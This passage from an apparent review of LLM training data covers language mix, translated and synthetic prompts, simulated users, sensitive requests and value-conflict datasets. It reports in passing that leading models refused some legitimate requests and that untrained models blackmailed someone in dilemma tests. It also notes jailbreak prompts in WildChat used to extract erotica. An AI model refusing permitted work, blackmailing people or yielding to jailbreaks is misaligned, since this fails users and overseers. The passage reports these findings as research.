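| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users | 92.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a free service | 78.0% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 56.0% | 17.6% | 4.1% | 10.3% |
| WildChat | Visitors to a free service | 52.9% | 2.7% | 13.4% | 11.6% |
| Alpaca | A model | 100% | None | None | None |
| Tülu 3 | People and models | 95.4% | Not given | 1.1% | 1.5% |
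| SmolTalk | Mostly models | 99.3% | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The figures are only roughly comparable because they were measured in different ways. Zhao and colleagues measured the first four sets turn by turn, Djuhera and colleagues labelled whole examples in Tülu 3 and SmolTalk, and OpenAI counts each user once, under the language they use most.

WildChat's English share looks close to ChatGPT's, but its mix of other languages differs. A quarter of its turns are in Chinese or Russian, which fits its many users in China and Russia. Spanish accounts for less than 3%. Portuguese, Arabic and dozens of other languages together make up the remaining 14.7%.

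The English share reported for Tülu 3 is probably too high. Djuhera and colleagues' own breakdown shows that Aya supplies 10% of the set, and *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about 2% of Aya is in English. If Tülu 3's sample of Aya has the usual mix of languages, English can't make up much more than 90% of the whole. A language model assigned the language labels and may have made mistakes. In SmolTalk, it labelled 0.4% of the examples as non-English, and many of those were sums with no words.

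Among languages with at least a million ChatGPT users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest as a share of users since July 2023. The open logs contain few real prompts in these languages, but developers can cheaply translate English prompts instead.

### What translation carries over

Translation changes the language of a prompt but keeps the request. Let $p_{g,\text{en}}$ be the share of English prompts that make a request of kind $g$. If a developer translates a random sample of them into language $\ell$, the expected share in the new set is

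$$p_{g,\ell}=p_{g,\text{en}}.$$

If 2% of the English prompts concern American college applications, about 2% of the Latvian ones will too. Requests that nobody made in English will be missing from every language.

Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Asking*, argue that models trained on prompts translated from English learn many languages through requests that reflect English speakers' needs and assumptions. They give the example of a request for Thanksgiving side dishes. A German translation can use the word *Erntedankfest*, the German harvest festival, but Germans don't usually mark that day with a large family dinner. Other requests assume a particular country's laws, schools or units of measurement. Translated prompts can also have unnatural phrasing, which linguists call translationese.

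Singh and colleagues give an example from Dolly, the dataset that Databricks employees wrote. One prompt asks whether "bleak" or "weary" is a species of fish. It works as a puzzle because "bleak" is both an adjective and the name of a fish. Translation software turned the words into the Spanish for "discouraged" and "tired", so neither option was a fish. A professional editor restored the fish's Spanish name, but the wordplay was still lost.

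Fluent speakers wrote prompts in their own languages for the Aya dataset. One Arabic speaker asked for a praise poem in khafif, a metre of classical Arabic verse. The answer follows the metre and begins with the claim that it is unseemly to praise kings.

An English speaker might ask for a poem in praise of a king, and software could translate that request into Arabic. But the translated prompt wouldn't mention a metre, so it wouldn't require the model to use one. A translated request for a sonnet would bring a European form into Arabic. Translation would produce a request for a specific Arabic metre only if an English speaker wanted an Arabic poem and knew the metre's name.

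### Can a model repair the translations?

Mora and colleagues tested whether a model could improve translated prompts by rewriting them. They collected real prompts from users around the world and kept only the 187,000 in English, which excluded any request typed in Greek or Ukrainian. Software then translated a separate sample of 10,000 of these English prompts into each of 12 languages: German, Spanish, Czech, Ukrainian, Greek, Hungarian, Slovak, Croatian, Lithuanian, Latvian, Basque and Welsh.

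Gemma 3, an open model from Google, then rewrote the translations to sound more natural. From these versions, it produced one set adapted to the local culture and another with harder tasks. Gemma also wrote all the responses. The team trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere on the different sets, including an equal mix of cultural and harder prompts. The rest of the training data stayed the same.

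| Test | Translated only | Natural | Cultural | Harder | Cultural and harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU (translated exam questions) | 52.5% | 53.1% | 57.9% | 54.5% | 57.2% |
| Include44 (local exams) | 47.0% | 46.9% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| School mathematics | 56.2% | 56.5% | 66.0% | 65.1% | 67.3% |
| Wins on difficult chatbot requests | – | 57.7% | 65.7% | 61.8% | 67.7% |
| Wins on creative writing | – | 63.8% | 66.1% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

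The last two rows show how often a GPT-4.1 judge preferred each model's answer to one from the model trained only on translations. The mixed set improved Global-MMLU accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. Mora and colleagues also report a 35.3% gain in preference wins on the difficult chatbot requests, which appears to be the model's win rate of 67.7% minus its loss rate.

More natural wording helped with open-ended writing but barely changed the exam and mathematics scores, so awkward translation wasn't the main obstacle on those tests. Changing the content of the prompts helped more, but the results don't show that cultural fit was the reason. On culture-sensitive questions in English, German and Spanish, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 67.0% with the cultural prompts and to 66.6% with the harder ones, even though Gemma was instructed not to change the harder prompts' topics.

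Longer responses may explain some of the gain from harder prompts. Responses to these prompts averaged 5,322 characters, compared with 2,451 for the translated prompts, so the model had about twice as much text to learn from. Length can't explain the gain from the cultural prompts, because their responses were slightly shorter than those to the translated prompts.

The method was less reliable in languages the models handled less well. Software removed rewritten examples that came out in the wrong language, which left 9,517 of the harder examples in German but only 5,287 in Basque. In Basque and Welsh, the more natural prompts led to worse mathematics scores than the plain translations. The team could arrange human judgements only in German and Spanish, on 80 creative-writing prompts. The judges preferred the model trained on the mixed set.

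Since a model did the rewriting, the experiment doesn't show what speakers of these languages would have asked. One English prompt was about whether someone in the UK could have a permanent job and a part-time job at the same time. The culturally adapted Spanish version is still about the UK, though it changes the permanent job to a full-time one. Gemma was following its instructions to preserve each prompt's intent and keep any place essential to it. A worker in Seville with two jobs would probably need to know about Spanish law instead.

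Mora and colleagues say that their rewrites bring the prompts closer to those of real users, but they didn't compare them with real prompts in any of the 12 languages. They measured naturalness partly by how predictable a text was to the base version of Gemma, which they acknowledge may favour text Gemma has altered. Both tests of open-ended answers also used translated prompts. The experiment gives good evidence that rewriting improves on plain translation, at least in these European languages, but it can't show how much better prompts from Basque or Welsh speakers would have been.

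### Who wrote Aya

In the Aya project, Cohere's research group asked volunteers fluent in each language to write both prompts and responses, whereas other multilingual projects, such as Community Alignment, collect people's preferences between responses. The Aya dataset has 204,114 prompt-response pairs in 65 languages. About 139,000 are original contributions, and the rest are volunteers' edits of earlier contributions, translations and other existing examples.

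Aya registered 2,997 people in 119 countries, including 346 in India. About 68% identified as male, a much higher proportion than among ChatGPT's current users, and 28.5% as female. More than two thirds were between 18 and 35. Aya's geography also differs from that of the older chat logs, with 58.8% of contributions in Asian languages and 27.4% in African ones.

The number of examples per language in Aya depends more on who volunteered than on how many people speak the language. Malagasy has 14,597 examples and Kurdish has 79, though both have tens of millions of speakers. Half of the languages had 15 or fewer contributors, and 12 had five or fewer. Zulu and Sindhi had one each, so a model trained on Aya's Zulu prompts learns from the requests that one volunteer thought of.

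Some gaps had causes outside recruiters' control. Burmese started with 35 motivated volunteers, but they withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar. Burmese is now one of the three fastest-growing languages on ChatGPT.

Contributors also had different aims from ordinary users. The project encouraged them to write about their culture, literature, history and region, and awarded points for contributions. Published examples include questions about who wrote the Acadian book *La Sagouine*, how many nests a pigeon tower in the Iranian city of Meybod has, and what nasi lemak is. These questions teach a model about places that English prompts neglect. However, few Malaysians need a chatbot to explain nasi lemak, and they may need help with a tenancy agreement or a job application, which a dataset of cultural questions can leave out.

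The name "Aya" on a list of sources can also be misleading, because it can refer to either of two datasets. The smaller one has 204,114 examples that people wrote or edited. The larger Aya Collection has 513 million examples in 114 languages, which the project made by translating 19 datasets and putting others into templates written by fluent speakers. The smaller dataset would make up only about 0.04% of a set that size. Developers who report using Aya should say which dataset they used.

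### Several languages in one message

Many multilingual people mix languages when they type. A Tamil speaker might write "landlord-ku oru letter ezhuthanum", meaning "I need to write a letter to the landlord". The message combines English nouns with Tamil grammar and uses the Latin alphabet.

None of the language shares for the open datasets show how common mixed-language messages are. The software that Zhao and colleagues used on WildChat gave each turn a single language, so it would have labelled a message mixing Tamil and English as English, Tamil or something else. OpenAI assigns one language to each user in its figures, which also hides people who switch languages between messages.

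Singh and colleagues describe some prompts in the Aya Collection as "code-mixed", the usual term for text that combines languages. These prompts put an English instruction before a passage in another language, which Singh and colleagues distinguish from the way people mix languages in conversation. A model trained on them may learn to summarise a Tamil article when asked in English but still have little practice with conversational messages that mix the two languages.

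Synthetic methods can reduce language mixing in the data. Mora and colleagues told Gemma to prefer native words and to use standard local terms instead of English borrowings, for example for sports. They also removed examples that software identified as the wrong language. Filters that keep only English can also discard mixed messages, so these may be missing from both the English set and the translated set.

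Singh and colleagues left out machine translations of prompts into Standard Arabic in Latin letters because they found so many errors in them. This was sensible quality control, but it removed examples of a way of writing that many Arabic speakers use on their phones.

### Simulated users and varieties of English

A prompt set with the right share of English can still represent some English speakers poorly. Developers increasingly use user simulators, models that play the user's part in a conversation, to test assistants or write training dialogues. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined how well these simulators stand in for people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria in *Lost in Simulation*.

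Participants talked to a customer-service assistant running on GPT-4o. Each received four shopping tasks, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches or changing an order to the cheapest desk lamp. A conversation succeeded if the assistant made exactly the right changes to the shop's database and gave all the required information. The team chose 18 tasks at six difficulty levels, measured by how often the assistant had succeeded when GPT-4o also played the customer.

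The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. Participants from the other countries were aged 18 to 34. Each group had about 40 people, except AAVE speakers aged 55 and over, of whom the team could recruit only 22.

To compare people with simulated users, Seshadri and colleagues calculated a calibration error:

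$$E=\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,\left|s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{sim}}\right|.$$

Here $s_i^{\text{human}}$ and $s_i^{\text{sim}}$ are the assistant's success rates with people and simulated users at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. An error of zero means the simulator predicted the success rate correctly at every level. The table gives the results for people aged 18 to 34.

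| Group | Calibration error (percentage points) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, AAVE | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The simulated users represented AAVE speakers and Indian participants least accurately. Across all ages, the assistant succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for AAVE speakers. With simulated users, it succeeded on 50.0%, so a developer relying on the simulator would have predicted the average for Standard American English speakers almost exactly but overestimated the average for AAVE speakers by more than ten percentage points.

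The difference in success between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. Some of the differences in calibration error may also be due to chance, because each of these groups had about 160 conversations spread over six levels of difficulty.

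The choice of tasks probably inflated the error for every group. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks using five simulated runs, then reused the success rates from those runs in the comparison. If the assistant failed a task in all five runs, bad luck may have contributed, so it would probably have done better in new runs even with the same simulator. This doesn't explain why the errors differed between groups, since all groups were compared with the same simulated results.

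It is also unclear how much of the gap came from dialect. Participants reported their race and everyday variety of English, but the study didn't measure how much AAVE appeared in their messages. People who usually speak AAVE may have written to a shopping assistant in more standard English.

Simulated users behaved differently from people. They used polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, about twice as often as human participants. They asked questions in 18.8% of turns, compared with 9.8% for all human participants and 4.3% for Nigerian participants. The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed the failure to the user alone in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. People misunderstood tasks or followed only some of the instructions more often than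 simulated users did.

The study tested an assistant rather than training one, but a simulator that writes follow-up messages for a training set could introduce the same patterns. The model would then train more on messages from polite customers who follow instructions closely than on messages from people who leave something out.

Changing the simulator's instructions reduced its calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. Telling it to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Seshadri and colleagues also gave the simulator a typical name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. This reduced the error for India by 7.9 points, made little difference for Nigeria and increased the error for Kenya by 8.6. A developer could not have detected these differences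 without the conversations with real people.

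## Sensitive requests and value conflicts

Simulated users are more polite than real ones, and synthetic prompts cover fewer sensitive subjects. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags sexual, violent and other unsafe text, on user messages from six datasets.

| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | User turns flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Visitors to a free service | 6.05% |
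| LMSYS-Chat-1M (sample of 1,000) | Visitors to a free service | 3.08% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 0.53% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who published their chats | 0.16% |
| Alpaca | A model | 0.01% |
| Dolly | Employees of one company | 0.00% |

Alpaca's 0.01% is about five of its 52,002 prompts. The tool flagged an even smaller share of Dolly, which people wrote for a contest at work, so prompts written by humans don't necessarily cover delicate subjects either. The share is highest in datasets where people typed prompts for their own purposes and without an account.

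Sexual content accounts for 88.51% of the flagged turns in WildChat. Some of it comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules. Seven popular jailbreaks, several of them for erotica, appear about 9,800 times, and just 211 users sent the most common one 3,903 times. Without the sexual turns, the flagged share would be about 0.7%, still far above Alpaca's.

These percentages depend on the classifier. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user turns, but both tools flagged only 3.73%. When Zhao and colleagues read messages that only one tool had flagged, they judged most of them toxic, so 6.05% is probably an underestimate.

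Developers have good reasons to leave much of this material out. In April and May 2023, the moderation tool flagged an even larger share of the chatbot's replies than of the users' messages, so a developer who trained a model on the full conversations would have taught it to comply with such requests. Synthetic prompts avoid this problem without requiring anyone to read the log.

A model needs training examples to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones about the same subject. A question about how someone could track a phone may come from a violent partner or from the person that partner is following. If the training set has no such questions, the model may refuse both people or help both.

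WildChat has many legitimate sensitive requests. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 label the sensitive topics in 5,000 English conversations, each from a different IP address. Healthcare came up in 4.1% of them, and politics or religion in 0.7%. One person asked about the minimum age for taking steroids in Estonia, and another asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for a very small dose. Someone else wrote that they felt lonely because their parents were divorcing. The researchers warn that WildChat may have attracted such requests, so these shares may be too high for chatbots in general.

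Developers can fill part of this gap with separate safety prompts, as the Tülu 3 team did, but safety filters can then remove some of the legitimate requests. Logs of real user queries already contain many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, while people who write safety prompts have to think of them themselves.

### Distress and opinions

Counselling conversations are among the hardest data to obtain because they are so private, and researchers increasingly generate them instead. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten collections of counselling dialogues. They used ESConv, a set of 1,300 English chats between people seeking help and trained peer supporters, as the standard. Two of the other collections were partly real and seven were synthetic. For most comparisons, the researchers split one synthetic collection in two by generation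 method, making eight synthetic sets. A model labelled the emotion in every message and the strategy behind each counsellor's reply, such as asking a question, giving advice or sharing a personal experience.

Real help-seekers often expressed gratitude and hope, as well as stress and disappointment, while synthetic patients most often expressed self-doubt, fear and anxiety. The two groups differ more in which emotions appear than in how concentrated they are. The five most common emotions make up a slightly smaller share of the synthetic messages (46%) than of the real ones (48%), which doesn't support Gong and colleagues' description of the synthetic range as narrower. Better evidence of narrowness is that the way distress rises and falls over a conversation varied less in every synthetic collection than in ESConv.

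The synthetic collections were also wrong in opposite directions. About 67% of the real conversations ended on a positive emotion, compared with 88% in one synthetic set. In another synthetic set, the patient's mood never switched between positive and negative in 57% of conversations.

The most persistent difference was in how patients responded to the counsellor. Let $X_t$ be the counsellor's strategy and $Y_t$ the patient's level of distress just before it. Gong and colleagues calculated the conditional mutual information

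$$I(X_t;\,Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t),$$

which measures how much the strategy helps to predict the patient's next level of distress once the current level is known. They also adjusted for the stage of the conversation, because both speakers may simply become more cheerful towards the end. The strategy was less informative in six of the eight synthetic sets than in ESConv. When the researchers used the counsellor's emotion instead of the strategy, the link was weaker in all eight.

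They then wrote more detailed instructions for GPT-4o, each targeting a particular weakness, and generated 100 conversations with and without each change.

| Measure | Real (ESConv) | Original prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a positive ending | 67.3% | 53.0% | 58.0% |
| Point where recovery begins (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Even use of strategies (1 = all equal) | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
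| Link from strategy to next distress level (bits) | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

Better instructions made the overall course of the conversations more realistic but did little to improve the exchange between the two speakers. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had this difficulty, and each closed less than 15% of the gap in how patients responded.

These results rely on one collection of real peer-support chats and on labels assigned by a model. Gong and colleagues also didn't train a chatbot on the dialogues. But in a training set, the patient's messages would serve as prompts. If those messages were synthetic, the patients would often recover on schedule regardless of the chatbot's replies, and the chatbot would get little practice at recognizing when its last reply had made things worse.

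People's opinions also vary in ways that models rarely reproduce. Wu and Khatua compared responses to a Reddit post for HumanLM, a Stanford project on simulating users. The post, discussed in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, asked whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives. A model with simple instructions gave a balanced answer. When told to behave like a person, it took a side, but gave much the same reasons each time.

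Real commenters mocked the post, responded emotionally or analysed why Reddit was becoming more political. One disagreed, saying that many people don't have the option of ignoring politics. Another agreed because they thought downvoting distorts which views people see.

Wu and Khatua also trained one simulator on 10,000 synthetic responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, rewarding each for similarity to the response in the data. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic responses but barely moved on the real ones. They attribute this to the similarity between language models. Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained on either dataset, could predict GPT-4o-mini's text about as well as its own, but much of the human text was far less predictable.

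A flat reward doesn't prove that the real responses contain more that is worth learning, since jokes and random remarks are also hard to predict. The examples also come from a single Reddit post, and commenters may be blunter there than in a private chat. Wu and Khatua say that more varied instructions, or a few real examples as seeds, might improve synthetic data.

### What people ask when invited to disagree

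Developers can also ask people for contested requests. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a platform for paid research. Participants first completed a survey about their background, values and what they wanted from a language model. They also wrote instructions for an ideal model in their own words.

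Each participant was then asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something on which people in their community or country would disagree. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the highest-rated model. PRISM contains 8,011 of these conversations, each linked to the participant's survey.

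The instructions had a large effect on what people asked. When invited to be controversial, they often raised abortion, gender identity or the Israel–Palestine conflict. When asked to write about something important to them, they more often brought up relationships, job searches and religion. With no guidance, they more often asked about popular culture, recipes and travel. A log of everyday use may therefore contain few contested questions even if its users have many.

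Kirk and colleagues sorted most of the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether people's backgrounds predicted which topics they chose. About 11% of the estimated effects were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Black participants asked less about climate change than white participants. People born in the United States asked about abortion more than those from any other region.

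Even so, people from different backgrounds often asked nearly the same question. In 84% of small groups of very similar prompts, the people who wrote them were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would give. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists.

This is evidence against a simple version of the worry about missing users, in which each group asks about its own set of subjects. But the 22 topics are broad, and a single relationships topic could include questions about both dating apps and arranged marriages. People who asked the same question also rated the answers differently, so a prompt alone doesn't show what its author wanted.

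Preferences between models varied with place and subject. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, while Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and the reverse was true of Claude 2. Some regional differences may be noise, because the rankings changed considerably from one random sample of 100 people to another.

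PRISM also reached some people who appear in no chatbot log, since only 84% of participants said they had used a language model before, even indirectly. Its main limits come from its recruitment. Participants had to write in English and were paid £9 an hour. The sample is still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and only the British and American parts were designed to match a national population. PRISM also instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room for advice on a complicated family problem.

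### Three ways to lose a value conflict

Suppose a woman writes: "dad had a stroke and my brothers want me home but ive just been offered the job i worked ten years for. what do i do". Reasonable people could agree on all the facts and still give her different advice. The training prompts might not include a problem like hers. If they do, the answers shown to raters may all give the same advice. If the answers differ, one judge may choose between them for everyone.

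Messages like hers are rare even in real logs. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used a model to search the opening messages of 10,000 English WildChat conversations. It found 92 requests for personal advice, of which 23 involved a clear conflict between values. The count is conservative because it excludes conflicts that appear later in a conversation or within a practical task.

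At that rate, the 302,406 WildChat prompts in Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT set would include about 700 requests for advice on a value conflict, or 0.03% of the whole set. Adding more real prompts would add very few such requests.

If the woman's message does reach the preference data, a developer will usually have one or more models write several answers independently. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested how much such answers vary. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday prompts and chose between answers that the team had edited to express different values.

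The team used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One contrasts reason and social change with religion and tradition, and the other individual autonomy with economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely along both dimensions in every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. They matched the preferences of only 41% of people. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way but less strongly, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

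Drawing more answers from the same model doesn't solve this efficiently. In the team's tests, a set of four included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. If every answer had the same independent chance $p$ of being traditional, then

$$1-(1-p)^4=0.15,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 4%. A rater would have to read 17 answers for an even chance of seeing one. For the woman with the job offer, four ordinary answers might all tell her to look into home care and avoid burning out. A rater who believes that a daughter's duty to her father comes first would have no way to express that view.

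Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They have one model write all the answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer that emphasised security rose from 30% to 53%.

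They then tested whether the wider choice of answers affected what a model could learn. For each of PRISM's prompts, GPT-4o picked the answer that better expressed a given value, and they trained Llama models on those choices. The fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the untrained ones only about half the time, close to chance, when the choices came from PRISM's original answers, which 21 different models had written. The rate was about 70–90% when the choices came from negatively correlated answers written by a single model. GPT-4o both selected the training answers and scored the results, so the exact figures depend on how it interprets each value. The comparison between versions of the data is more reliable because GPT-4o judged all of them.

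*Value Drifts* (2025) points to the same problem in two widely used preference sets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, where it found that the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed mainly in length, tone or style. If both answers advise the woman to balance work and family, the model can learn to phrase that advice more warmly but gets little training to offer different advice.

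Zhang, Milli and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. The team wrote some of the prompts and the raters wrote others. Raters explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons. The dataset covers only five languages, and what counts as a diverse set of values still depends on a model, so it may leave out some positions that people hold.

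At least ten people rated 2,582 of the prompts, which makes it possible to see how far they disagreed. Most preference datasets have one rater per prompt. Suppose that a share $s$ of people would tell the woman to take the job, and the rest would tell her to go home. Let $z$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which grows as the model shifts towards the answer that favours the job. Averaged over these people, the loss is

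$$-s\log\sigma(z)-(1-s)\log\sigma(-z),$$

and it is lowest when $\sigma(z)=s$. If 60% favour the job, training therefore aims for a $z$ of about 0.4. A single judge who always favours the job makes $s$ equal to 1, and the loss then keeps falling however large $z$ becomes.

Adding raters doesn't by itself produce a model that gives both kinds of advice. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, even the 60–40 split makes the odds of the job answer over the other about 58 times what they were in the reference model. A developer who takes a majority vote before training also discards the disagreement. Ratings from many people show that a conflict exists, but the developer still has to decide whether the model should, for example, explain both views or ask the woman what matters most to her.

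PRISM shows how the choice of judges can affect people who had no say. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of participants who picked one model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the American sample appeared slightly higher than when 100 representative Americans did, but non-white participants were worse off. No single model satisfied most people, and the most popular one was the favourite only 45% of the time it was on offer.

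### Generating conflicts on purpose

Value conflicts are so rare in logs that there is a strong case for generating them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh started from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which arranges 19 values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones further apart. They took 132 pairs of values from different parts of the circle and had models write situations in which the two values conflict. Quality checks left 1,501 scenarios, each with two short answers that favour opposite sides.

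In one scenario close to the woman's problem, the writer's aunt is exhausted from caring for the writer's grandmother during chemotherapy but insists she can manage. The writer has drafted a rota to share the work but fears that proposing it would humiliate the aunt. The message sets out both sides at length and ends with "How should I think about what matters most here?" A scenario about a water-sports event that could harm a protected bay ends with the same question. Someone whose father has just had a stroke is unlikely to write such a complete and balanced account.

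The scenarios did show that models serve some people's values better than others'. Poole and Jahanbakhsh matched them with survey responses from 152 real people and measured how well a model's advice reflected each person's priorities. Without information about the person, the average correlation was only 0.13. Telling the model which relevant values mattered to the person raised it to 0.37. Advice was hardest to fit to people who put achievement, status or power first, so a woman who cared most about her career might get the least suitable answer. A model measured these correlations. Human readers noticed a smaller change, rating the intended values only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale.

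Other projects construct value conflicts more systematically. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) derives 12 core pairs of conflicting values from an earlier version of Schwartz's theory, including power against concern for everyone's welfare. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) takes dilemmas from four classic works of literature and uses a logic program to check that a person could fulfil either of the two duties in each dilemma but not both. It combines the 156 dilemmas that passed with five ethical theories to make 780 training prompts.

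The logic check ensures that each dilemma forces a choice, but it also rules out solutions many families look for, such as the woman delaying the job by three months or sharing the care with her brothers. Training on these prompts also had a drawback, since it made models "decisive but pliable", according to the paper's subtitle.

The largest collection comes from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had three models write requests that set the two values against each other. In other versions, the user strongly favoured one of the values. The team used the resulting scenarios, more than 410,000 in all, to test models, not to train them. Twelve leading models gave substantially different answers in over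 70,000 cases. All the models, even those with extensive safety training, refused some legitimate requests.

This method can produce far more conflicts than any public log contains, but it is limited to what the generators will write. Many attempts on sensitive subjects ended in a refusal, and the team discarded them. Refusals and incomplete attempts together removed up to 9% of the planned scenarios. The three generators also favoured different topics, so the team used all of them.

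*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained models on a small set of generated prompts in which users ask for advice on ethically difficult situations. Claude wrote and revised the prompts, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on this set greatly reduced harmful actions in tests where the model itself faced a dilemma, such as whether to blackmail someone. The rate of such actions rose to 19% without the final rewrite of the answers, but only to 2%, within the margin of error, without the revision of the prompts.

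The experiment is good evidence that synthetic dilemmas can teach a model to behave well. But it uses a single document to determine the best answer to every question. This makes sense for blackmail, where Anthropic wants the same answer every time, but less sense for the woman with the job offer, unless the document instructs the model to help her apply her own values.

A developer can also combine generated prompts with many human judges. For its CoVal dataset, OpenAI generated prompts on contested subjects and recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank several answers to each. Participants also proposed and rated their own criteria for a good answer. OpenAI presents CoVal as a way to study disagreement rather than as a set of prompts with one correct answer each. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to read English, though they could explain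 their choices in their native language. OpenAI had selected the prompts beforehand, so participants couldn't submit dilemmas of their own.

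## Whether the source of prompts changes the trained model

Leaving people's requests out of a training set harms them only if the trained model serves them worse. Several research groups have trained the same base model on different prompt collections and compared the results. Models trained on synthetic prompts score higher in many of these comparisons and lower in others. In most of the comparisons, the answers paired with the prompts also differ, and the scores are averages over test questions rather than results for particular users.

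### Synthetic sets that beat chat logs

The best-known result against the worry about missing users is from 2024 and is now dated. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on several public datasets and on prompts from Magpie, their method of having a chat model write the user's message. They used two tests in which a GPT-4 model judges the answers. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions chosen from real user interactions. Its score is the percentage of cases in which the judge prefers the trained model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult user queries and compares the answers with those of an older GPT-4. The last column gives the average of seven tests with fixed answers, such as multiple-choice exams and school mathematics.

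| Training set | Who wrote the prompts | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Fixed-answer tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users | 112,000 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 61.7 |
| WildChat | Visitors to a free service | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 | 62.3 |
| UltraChat | A model | 208,000 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 62.7 |
| Evol-Instruct | A model rewriting seeds | 143,000 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 62.0 |
| Magpie | Llama 3 8B | 300,000 | 22.7 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
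| Magpie | Llama 3 70B | 300,000 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 61.6 |

Magpie also won in every task category of WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks selected from real chat logs. This is the strongest part of the result, because real users wrote the test requests but not Magpie's training prompts.

UltraChat and Evol-Instruct are also synthetic, and both scored below ShareGPT on the two judged tests, so the table doesn't show that synthetic prompts are better in general. On the fixed-answer tests, all six sets scored within about one point of each other. The gap between two synthetic methods can also be larger than the gap between Magpie and WildChat. When Xu and colleagues used the same Llama 3 8B chat model to produce 100,000 examples each with Magpie and Self-Instruct, Magpie scored 20.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and Self-Instruct scored 7.2.

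In 2025 Zhu and colleagues reported a smaller lead for synthetic prompts, again with Llama 3 8B. The model scored 18.87 on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on their million synthetic prompts based on web pages, compared with 16.77 for the 29,000 human prompts in RealQuestions and 14.62 for WildChat. The synthetic set was about 34 times as large as RealQuestions. When trained on a random 100,000 of the synthetic prompts, the model scored 15.63, below its RealQuestions score, though Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether they adjusted this figure for length.

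RealQuestions is a selection of unusually demanding prompts, so its score doesn't show how a random sample of human prompts would do. Zhu and colleagues took the WildChat score from the Magpie paper, which used different training settings, so it isn't a second piece of evidence either.

### The answers change with the prompts

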